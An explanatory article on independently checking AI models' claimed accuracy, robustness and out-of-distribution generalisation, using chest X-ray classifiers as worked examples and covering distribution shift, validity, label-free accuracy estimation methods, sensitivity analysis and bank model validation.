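# Independent evaluation of the accuracy, robustness and generalisation of AI models

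## What claims of accuracy, robustness and generalisation mean

Independent evaluation of an AI model means that someone other than its developer, with no stake in the result, checks how well it works. Developers usually publish a score for a model that reads medical images, sorts job applications or answers questions, and hospitals, regulators and customers then have to decide how far to rely on that score. These scores mostly concern three properties. Accuracy is how often the model is right. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when something disturbs its inputs, such as noise in an image or a typing error in a question. Generalisation is how well it works on cases unlike those in its training data.

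A developer might claim that its chest X-ray classifier is 92% accurate. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. This one takes an X-ray, computes a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia, and reports pneumonia when the score exceeds a threshold. A hospital can do very little with the 92% figure alone because it doesn't know which patients the developer tested on, who decided which of them had pneumonia, what the threshold was, or how staff took and processed the images.

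The patients alone can differ a great deal between hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the USA, then tested them on radiographs from there, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, appeared in about 10% of the NIH test radiographs, 32% of the Stanford ones and 3% of those from Hanoi.

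A model's measured accuracy also depends on which labels are treated as correct. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 Cambridge examinations twice, once using only the image and once using only the written report. Of the 794 findings that the radiologists marked as present on the images, they marked 469 (59%) as absent when working from the reports. For one group of models, the rankings on atelectasis under the two sets of labels were almost uncorrelated, so a hospital buying the top-ranked model could have chosen a different one depending on the labels used.

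### Accuracy, and why it can mislead

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the right answer. Let $P$ be the source distribution: the population of cases that supplied the training data and, usually, the first test data. The accuracy of $f$ on $P$ is

$$A_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big]=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x)=y].$$

Accuracy is the probability that the model gets a case drawn at random from the population $P$ right. This equals its average score over endlessly many draws, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A model's accuracy is defined only for a specified population. A test on a thousand radiographs estimates this probability.

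If 8% of the radiographs show pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is 92% accurate. Accuracy alone is therefore nearly useless when a condition is rare. It is also nearly useless when one kind of error does more harm than another, because a missed pneumonia and a false alarm each count as one error.

Two other measures separate the errors. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model correctly leaves alone. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two, with the frequency of the condition (its prevalence) as the weight:

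$$\text{accuracy}=\text{prevalence}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{prevalence})\times\text{specificity}.$$

The do-nothing program has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94.8% has the same accuracy, 92%, but is more useful.

Both measures depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because it leaves out the threshold, a good AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions. One classifier that Chapagai and colleagues tested still had an AUC above 0.82 for oedema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, but at the threshold tuned on NIH data its sensitivity fell from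 42% to 0.8%, or about one case in 121.

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the condition occurs, so that about 30% of the patients it gives a score of 0.3 have the condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to choosing performance measures, recommends that evaluators concentrate on ranking, calibration and clinical utility. It warns that miscalibrated scores lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

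### Robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation

A robustness claim needs to state which changes it covers. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides robustness into "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and "robustness to what", meaning the disturbances. The paper discusses the EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust but leaves both choices open because it sets no metrics or thresholds.

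Let $C$ be a set of changes $c$, such as blur, noise or a slight tilt. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define average-case robustness as

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(c(x))=y]\Big].$$

That is, pick a change at random, roughly as often as it occurs in practice, apply it to a random case, and take the probability that the model is still right. Worst-case robustness is stricter:

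$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(c(x))=y\ \text{for every}\ c\in C].$$

Here a case counts as a success only if the model gets it right under every change in the set $C$. This is the natural measure when an attacker picks the change, and researchers then usually let $C$ contain every change below some small size.

Papers define worst-case robustness differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as the lowest accuracy that any one small change produces, which, read literally, applies the same change to every image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) defines it image by image, as the probability that a random image lies farther than a set distance from the nearest input that the model gets wrong. The difference can be large. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate under noise, 86% under blur and 70% under tilt, all equally common. Its average-case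 robustness is 82%, and its accuracy under the single worst change is 70%. But if different images fail under different changes, the share classified correctly under all three could be as low as 46%.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that altering an image doesn't change the correct answer. That assumption is safe for a slight tilt, but not for a blur strong enough to erase a small nodule, since a radiologist couldn't find the nodule in that image either. The figures also need to be reported alongside accuracy on the unaltered images, because a model that performs equally poorly on both shows no loss of accuracy.

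For generalisation, let $Q$ be the target distribution, the population on which someone means to use the model. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on a $Q$ that differs from $P$:

$$A_Q(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[f(x)=y].$$

$A_Q$ is the probability that the model is right on a random case from the new population. To estimate it, the evaluator needs new cases with new labels, whereas in a robustness test the evaluator alters old cases and already knows the answers.

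Differences in label quality can distort comparisons of a model's accuracy between hospitals. For one of the classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues studied, the average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford over the eight findings that both sites label. Over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise is probably due to cleaner labels, as the researchers also suggest, because a model is unlikely to read another hospital's radiographs better than those of the hospital it was trained on. Five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports.

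### Three kinds of distribution shift

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. Its effect depends on which part of the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes ($P(x)\neq Q(x)$), but the chance of each answer given an input stays the same ($P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$). Suppose the new hospital treats older patients. More of its radiographs show enlarged hearts and worn spines, but a radiograph of any given appearance is as likely to mean pneumonia as before. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a related but harder case, diversity shift, in which the test cases come from a region of inputs that the training data did not cover. Children's radiographs would be such a region for a model trained only on adults.

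In label shift, the frequency of the answers changes ($P(y)\neq Q(y)$), but the inputs that go with each answer do not ($P(x\mid y)=Q(x\mid y)$). An example is moving the classifier with 60% sensitivity and 94.8% specificity from a clinic where 8% of patients have pneumonia to a winter emergency ward where 30% do. X-rays for each diagnosis look the same in both places, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Accuracy drops from 92% to 84% because more patients have pneumonia, and the model is less accurate on those patients. The chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia rises from 50% to 83%. Scores calibrated at the clinic are too low for the ward.

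Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, beyond what a new base rate explains. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy ground-glass opacity, a hazy pattern in the lungs. Radiologists might once have labelled some of these patterns bacterial pneumonia, but after 2020 they might label them COVID-19 pneumonia. A model from 2019 would still give the old label to the same image.

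Medical papers often use their own terms for these shifts. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses "population shift" roughly for covariate shift, "prevalence shift" for label shift and "annotation shift" for concept shift. In practice, these shifts also tend to occur together. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) therefore built a method that distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and mixtures of the two, reasoning that the right remedy depends on which has occurred.

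### Three questions about a result

An evaluator can compute all of these measures correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Social scientists treat this as a problem of validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) applies the concept of validity to AI as three questions about a specific claim.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property that the claim is about. If the labels for the X-ray classifier come from reports, the 92% measures agreement with what radiologists wrote when they also knew the patient's history, which may or may not be what the buyer wants. High agreement among labellers doesn't establish construct validity. In the Cambridge data of Fytas and colleagues, two radiologists who labelled reports for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other matter) reached a kappa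 of 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but agreement between report labels and image labels was only about 0.22. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the same point about tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark.

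A study has internal validity if its evidence supports its conclusion within the setting of the study. It lacks internal validity if the same patient appears in both the training and test data, or if the model has learned to recognise the scanner in the ward with the sickest patients. Mukundan and colleagues point out that splitting one dataset at random doesn't solve the scanner problem, because both parts contain the same artefact. They use the term more broadly than is traditional. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) keeps the traditional meaning, which is whether access to the AI system, and nothing else, caused the difference between two groups of people. It treats statistical soundness, such as having enough participants, as a separate question.

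External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to the people, places, times and working practices of actual use. This is often the weakest point. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems and found none with high external validity. The questions it used to assess each study would apply equally well to the X-ray claim, although its subject is far from radiology.

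### The form of a checkable claim

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices, found agreement that reporting is weak. Under the randomised-trial guidelines, each study should specify the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold. Mukundan and colleagues add the time horizon, the role of the output in the decision, the assumptions, and the changes that would call for a new validation. With these details added, the invented claim might read as follows.

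| Part of the claim | The X-ray classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | Version 2.1, threshold 0.35 |
| Task | Flag pneumonia on a frontal chest radiograph so that a radiologist reads it sooner |
| Population | 1,000 adults, a random sample from the emergency departments of three named hospitals, January to June 2026; 80 with pneumonia |
| Conditions | Two named scanner types; unreadable images left out and counted |
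| Measure | Accuracy 92%, sensitivity 60%, specificity 94.8%, against the majority view of three radiologists who saw only the image |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals: accuracy 90–94%, sensitivity 49–71% |
| Assumptions | Patients, scanners and diagnostic criteria stay as they were; image-only labels are the right standard for this task |

Another team could repeat this test and check whether its result agrees. The table also shows that 80 cases of pneumonia provide little information about sensitivity, which was not apparent from the original 92%. For a language model, the conditions would include the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which the evaluator runs the model.

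"Data" in such a claim can refer to four things. Developers use training data to set the model's internal parameters. They use tuning data to choose between versions and to fix settings such as the threshold. Many papers call tuning data "validation data", which can be confused with validity. Test data are used to calculate the published score, and in a held-out test they come from the source distribution but are not used in training. Deployment data are the inputs the model receives in use, and they often have no labels.

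Four assumptions connect the test data to the deployment data. The first is that the test cases represent the population in the claim, including patients whose images were discarded or whose diagnosis was never followed up. The second is that the labels record the disease, since a record can be accurate and still record something else. The third is that conditions stay the same over time, although scanners, patients and diagnostic criteria all change. The fourth is that success on the test task bears on the job the model will do. A good score for spotting pneumonia, for example, doesn't establish that patients get treated sooner. An evaluator can investigate some of these assumptions by drawing a new sample or asking for second opinions on the labels. But without labels from the target population, an evaluator still has to make assumptions about it, however much source data there is.

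## Estimating accuracy on a new population without labelled data

A hospital considering buying the X-ray classifier may have thousands of its own radiographs but no reliable labels for them. An evaluator then has the model, labelled cases from the source distribution $P$, and unlabelled cases from the target distribution $Q$. Labelling the target cases takes radiologists' time, so the evaluator may want to estimate the accuracy on $Q$ from the existing data. The estimate depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about how the two populations differ.

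### A worked example

In a hypothetical source sample of 1,000 patients, 500 are ill. A model's only input is whether the radiograph shows a certain finding, which appears in 450 of the ill patients and 200 of the healthy ones. The model classifies everyone with the finding as ill and everyone else as healthy, so it is right about 450 ill patients and 300 healthy ones, and its accuracy is 75%.

At the new hospital 45% of patients have the finding, against 65% in the source sample. Nobody has diagnosed these patients.

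Suppose first that this is label shift, so that illness has become rarer or more common but each group looks the same as before. The finding then still appears in 90% of ill patients and 40% of well ones. If $\pi$ is the share of ill patients in the target,

$$0.9\,\pi+0.4\,(1-\pi)=0.45,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=0.1.$$

Of every 1,000 target patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of them have the finding. The other 900 are well, and 540 of them do not have it. The model therefore classifies 630 patients correctly, an accuracy of 63.0%.

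Under covariate shift, the finding means the same as before. A patient who has it is ill with probability 450/650, or 69.2%, and a patient who lacks it is well with probability 300/350, or 85.7%. The accuracy is

$$0.45\times 0.692+0.55\times 0.857=0.783,$$

or 78.3%.

Without any assumptions, every target patient with the finding could be ill and every other patient well, which would make the model 100% accurate. The reverse could also be true, which would make it 0% accurate. The evaluator has observed only that 45% of patients have the finding, which is consistent with both cases.

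The label shift assumption implies that 10% of the target patients are ill, while covariate shift implies 39%. A doctor could check these figures by diagnosing 50 of these patients, chosen at random. About 5 would be ill under label shift and about 20 under covariate shift.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption about the type of shift. If only 30% of the new patients had the finding, label shift would be impossible, because under label shift 40% would have it even if nobody were ill. But *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

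### Why no method works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result behind this example in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that the evaluator knows the whole source distribution $P(x,y)$ and the whole distribution of target inputs $Q(x)$, so small samples are not the problem. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions allow only one value for it. Their Proposition 1 states that, for arbitrary classifiers, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if $Q(y\mid x)$, the probability of each answer given an input in the target, is also identifiable.

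$Q(x)$ and $Q(y\mid x)$ together determine the target distribution, so anyone who knows both can compute any classifier's accuracy on it.

For the other direction, suppose that the possible answers are 0 and 1, and that two candidates, $Q_1(y\mid x)$ and $Q_2(y\mid x)$, both fit everything the evaluator knows. One possible classifier answers 0 wherever $Q_1$ gives answer 1 a higher chance than $Q_2$ does, and answers 1 wherever $Q_1$ gives it a lower chance. On all these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often if $Q_1$ is true, so its accuracy is lower under $Q_1$ than under $Q_2$. The evaluator cannot tell which of the two is true.

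The proof depends on being able to choose the classifier. For a given classifier, two candidates can happen to give the same accuracy, because fewer errors on some inputs can offset more errors on others. An evaluator who doesn't know $Q(y\mid x)$ can't tell whether this has happened.

It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). In the worked example, any method receives the same data under label shift and covariate shift, so it returns the same estimate, but the true accuracy is 63.0% under one and 78.3% under the other. Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with inputs from two overlapping bell curves, one for each answer, and state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong and rests on a sign error in the appendix. If the two answers are equally common in the source and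 the classifier's cut-off lies halfway between the curves, both assumptions give the source accuracy. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that, for models that output a set of possible answers, more target inputs give a more precise estimate of $Q(x)$ but don't show which labelling of those inputs is correct. It also notes that guarantees without target labels remain possible under covariate shift, label shift or any other assumption that ties the target to the source.

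### Importance weighting

Once an evaluator has chosen one of these assumptions, the source cases can stand in for the target. Each source case counts for more or less than one, depending on how much more common its kind is in the target. This is importance weighting:

$$A_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w\cdot\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}Q(x)/P(x)&\text{under covariate shift}\\ Q(y)/P(y)&\text{under label shift.}\end{cases}$$

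In the example, under covariate shift, patients with the finding have a weight of 0.45/0.65 = 0.692 and the others have a weight of 0.55/0.35 = 1.571. The 450 ill patients whom the model gets right then count as 311.5 and the 300 well ones as 471.4, so the estimated accuracy is 783 out of 1,000. Under label shift, ill patients have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and well patients 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the estimate is 90 + 540 = 630 out of 1,000.

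The weights are harder to get in practice. For covariate shift, the evaluator needs a second model to estimate how much more common each kind of image is in the target, because no two radiographs are identical. For label shift, the evaluator needs the frequency of illness in the target, which nobody has observed, and has to infer it from the model's outputs, as in the equation for $\pi$. This inference fails if the outputs don't differ between ill and well patients. If the finding had been equally common in both groups, we could not have used its frequency to estimate $\pi$. The same weights can also correct the model's scores for the new base rate, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out.

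Both versions also require the source data to cover the target. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025), which deals with predicting students' outcomes, includes among its standard assumptions that any pattern of inputs found in the target must have a positive probability of occurring in the source. If the source contains no children, reweighting cannot add them. Suppose children make up 5% of the new hospital's patients. The covariate shift assumption then determines the model's accuracy on the adults, but its accuracy on the children could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the possible values for overall accuracy span 5 percentage points.

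The estimate is also unreliable when the source data include few patients from a group that is common in the target population. If 10 of the 1,000 source patients belong to a group that makes up 30% of the target, each of them gets a weight of 30, and the estimated accuracy for that group depends on 10 people.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs an extreme case in which source and target inputs alternate along a line, very close together. Every source point has the answer 0 and every target point has the answer 1. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both populations, so no point changes its answer. The two sets of inputs are also nearly indistinguishable by the paper's distance measure. Yet a simple cut-off rule that is perfect on the source gets almost all of the target wrong. Giving every point a tiny probability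 in both populations would formally satisfy the coverage requirement, but a labelled source sample of ordinary size would almost never include the points that make up most of the target. The paper is about training classifiers, but an evaluator with the same data would be just as badly misled. With images, covariate shift is useful only if we also assume that similar inputs have similar answers.

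### A bound on the target error

An evaluator who doesn't want to name the type of shift can try to bound the damage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound of this kind. Let $H$ be a set of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and let $e_P(h)$ and $e_Q(h)$ be the share of source and target cases that a classifier $h$ gets wrong. Then for every $h$ in $H$

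$$e_Q(h)\;\le\; e_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

The distance $d(P,Q)$ comes from comparing pairs of classifiers in $H$. Any two of them disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and $d$ is twice the largest gap between those shares over all pairs. The last term is

$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[e_P(h')+e_Q(h')\big],$$

the combined error of the single classifier that does best on both populations together. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.

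To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the share of target inputs on which the two disagree. That share is at most $\tfrac12 d$ larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree. Two classifiers can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of source inputs on which they disagree is at most $e_P(h)+e_P(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

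An evaluator can measure $e_P(h)$ on labelled source cases and can estimate the distance from unlabelled cases alone, usually by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate this classifier is, the further apart the populations are. But $\lambda$ includes an error rate on the target, so nobody can measure it without target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments they treated $\lambda$ as negligible.

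In the worked example, $H$ contains four rules: call everyone ill, call no one ill, follow the finding, or do the opposite. Half the distance is 0.20, the gap between 65% and 45%. Under covariate shift, $\lambda$ is 0.467 and the upper bound on the model's error rate in target patients is 91.7%, while the actual rate is 21.7%. Under label shift, $\lambda$ is 0.60 and the bound is 105%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

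The experiments had a similar outcome. The researchers classified product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. The bound and the true errors were both higher for more distant sources. The bound can therefore help a developer choose between sources, but it couldn't have certified any of these classifiers.

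### Average Thresholded Confidence

Other methods use the model's confidence. Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is the confidence. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence on target cases. If the scores of the model in the worked example were perfectly calibrated on the source population, its confidence would be 69.2% for patients with the finding and 85.7% for those without, and the average over the target would be 78.3%. This is the estimate that assumes covariate shift, and the method gives it even when the shift is a label shift.

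Garg and colleagues proposed a refinement, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which works as follows.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out labelled source cases. Say it is 92%.
2. Score how sure the model is about each of these cases, using either its confidence or the negative entropy of its probabilities, which is high when one answer has most of the probability.
3. Find the threshold that 92% of the source cases exceed.
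4. Run the model on the unlabelled target cases and count the share above the same threshold. If it is 81%, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

Some cases above the threshold can be wrong. In the source data, the threshold makes the number of mistakes above it equal to the number of right answers below it, so the two cancel. The estimate is correct for the target data if the two numbers are equal there too, which the evaluator can't check without labels.

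Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets and measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. For natural shifts away from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the gap was 0.8 percentage points for ATC with negative entropy and recalibrated scores, and 5.8 for the best earlier method. For natural shifts away from CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the gaps were 2.9 and 4.8 points. Garg and colleagues describe ATC's estimates as two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but this doesn't hold on every dataset. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, the gaps were 4.5 and 4.8 points.

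All the methods did much worse when the target contained new subpopulations, meaning kinds of object that belong to a known category but were missing from the training data. This is another case of the coverage problem. On the Living-17 test, ATC's gap grew from 4.2 points with familiar subpopulations to 11.4 with new ones, and on Nonliving-26 it was 18.3 with new ones.

The paper also proves that ATC works in a small artificial setting, where a linear classifier uses one genuine feature and one shortcut, and the target differs only in how often the shortcut points to the right answer. ATC succeeds because every mistake has lower confidence than every case in which the shortcut points to the right answer. If the genuine feature's values also no longer extend as far from the boundary between the two answers in the target, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

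### Results across many shifts

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ATC with nine other methods on 29 test datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Earlier papers had mostly tested on artificially corrupted images, changes of image style and differences in how the data were collected. Several had compared only models of the same architecture, where correlations above 0.95 were common. *ODP-Bench* compared models across architectures and added shifts in camera location, background and demographics, which earlier papers had seldom covered.

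For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. This test is more lenient than the one Garg and colleagues used. A method that put every model's accuracy 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation doesn't mean a hospital could rely on the estimated accuracy.

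The table gives results for three of the stronger methods. Agreement estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer. COTT compares the model's predicted answers on the target with the mix of true answers in the source.

| Target dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
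| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only ill women (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The good results on NICO++ fit the theory. Yu and colleagues suggest that its background changes are mostly covariate shift, with little change in the relation between images and labels.

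The last three datasets have subpopulation shifts with strong shortcuts. In CelebA, models classify whether a face has blond hair. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so models learn to use sex as a shortcut. The target consists only of blond men, and the models tend to classify them as not blond with high confidence. A method based on confidence counts these mistakes as correct predictions. On CheXpert, COTT has a correlation of −0.85, so a hospital that used it to pick the model with the best predicted score would probably get one of the worst.

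In each of these three tests, every image in the target also has the same right answer, since everyone in the CelebA target is blond and everyone in the CheXpert target is ill. That is an extreme change in how often each answer occurs, and Yu and colleagues note that COTT assumes a small one. To check whether this explains the failures, they ran five methods on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one category at a time. Each target again had only one right answer, but there was no strong shortcut. ATC's correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, and four of the five methods did well on most categories. This suggests that the shortcuts were the main cause of the failures, although PACS differs from the other three datasets in other ways.

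These methods are least reliable when a model uses a shortcut that fails in the target population, which is also when a hospital most needs a warning. A high accuracy estimate from ATC is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the evaluator has separate reasons to think the model doesn't depend on shortcuts.

### Sensitivity analysis

An evaluator can avoid relying on a single assumption by reporting how the estimate changes as that assumption fails by increasing amounts. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) describes this approach, called sensitivity analysis, as a systematic exploration of how conclusions change under hypothetical violations of their assumptions.

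One version, the "exponential tilt", starts from covariate shift and changes the chance of each answer by a fixed rule. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) lists it among the ways of evaluating a model before the target population has any recorded outcomes. When there are two possible answers, the tilt multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor for every patient, and each factor gives one estimate of accuracy. The tilt includes both rival assumptions in the worked example, where a factor of 1 is covariate shift and a factor of 1/9 is exactly the label shift calculated earlier.

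Another version lets the relation change in any direction but limits the size of the change. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which studies language models that imitate consumers in market research, sets a limit $\Gamma$ on how much the average answer for any kind of input may differ between source and target. The evaluator computes the best and worst results for each $\Gamma$ and checks whether the conclusion holds for every plausible value. In the example, $\Gamma$ limits how much the chance of illness may change among patients with the finding and among those without it.

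| What the evaluator assumes about the target | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The chance of illness given the finding is unchanged (covariate shift) | 78.3% |
| The odds of illness are half as high, with or without the finding | 74.6% |
| The odds are a quarter as high | 69.0% |
| The odds are a ninth as high (label shift) | 63.0% |
| The chance of illness differs by at most 5 points, in any direction | 73.3–83.3% |
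| It differs by at most 10 points | 68.3–88.3% |
| It differs by at most 20 points | 58.3–95.2% |
| Nothing | 0–100% |

If the hospital needs at least 70% accuracy, the model meets the requirement as long as the chance of illness differs by no more than 8.3 percentage points. It is much easier for doctors to discuss whether a difference of that size is likely than whether covariate shift holds exactly.

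*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026), which is about generalising clinical trial results to new populations, sets the limit differently, using a ratio $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda=2$, each outcome is at most twice and at least half as likely in the target as in the source, for patients with the same characteristics. In the example, the lowest possible accuracy would then be 56.6%.

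The main objection to worst-case figures is that they are too loose to use. A hospital told that accuracy is between 58% and 95% may learn nothing that affects its decision, and the Ben-David bound was looser still. Yu and colleagues say that distributionally robust optimisation, which trains models for the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, has a related problem of "over-pessimism". The worst distribution is often one that no real hospital would have.

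An evaluator can consider only shifts that could plausibly happen. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, ask the user to name the variables that may change, the variables that must keep their distribution, and a proportion of the test cases, such as 80%. Their method then finds the 80% of cases on which the model does worst, choosing cases only by the variables that may change and preserving the distribution of the fixed ones. This let them examine how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered a certain blood test less often for the same kinds of patient. When they allowed all the inputs to shift instead, the worst case had a very different age distribution, which was irrelevant to the question. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) likewise searches for the worst loss within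 a stated set of shifts, using only data from the training distribution. Both methods still need data that cover the kinds of cases found in the new population. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that an evaluator can't use data from an emergency department to predict how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

The evaluator must also decide how large a shift to allow. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* recommends using the measured covariate shift as a guide, citing Jin and colleagues (2025), who found that concept shift is typically no larger. This is a useful starting point, but concept shift can be larger. In the worked example, the frequency of the finding falls by 20 percentage points. If the cause is label shift, the chance of illness among patients with the finding falls by 49 points, from 69% to 20%. An evaluator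 who allowed a shift of only 20 points would still have reported a range containing the true accuracy of 63.0%, but only by luck.

Comparisons between models can give much tighter results than estimates for each model alone. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* bounds the difference between the errors of two models that predict survival. A simple bound on the difference in accuracy between two classifiers needs no assumption about the shift. Their accuracy can differ only on cases where they give different answers, and an evaluator can count those cases without labels. If a hospital's current classifier and its proposed replacement disagree on 6% of the hospital's radiographs, switching can't raise or lower accuracy on those radiographs by more than 6 percentage points.

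## Reviewing a model's design and assumptions

The reliability of an estimate for a new population depends on the assumptions behind it. An evaluator can question many of these assumptions before running the model, by reading how the developer chose the data, defined the correct answers and calculated the published score. Such a design review usually costs much less than a new test, and it can show which test would be worth paying for. Banks and medical researchers have written procedures for these reviews.

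### Model validation in banks

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. The current US guidance on checking these models is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion article in American Banker, SR 11-7 was a response to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had relied, without sufficient independent challenge, on models that underestimated correlations under extreme stress.

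A review of conceptual soundness examines the design choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the developer's own tests. If a bank built its model for predicting loan defaults on loans made between 2012 and 2019, the validator would ask why the data contain no recession, and whether income would predict default equally well during one. When a model has no theory that a validator could usefully examine, the agencies suggest interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to an output, or a comparison with other models.

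Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of last year's borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected after changes in products, clients or market conditions. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need may use the model before validation, and the agencies then advise it to consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

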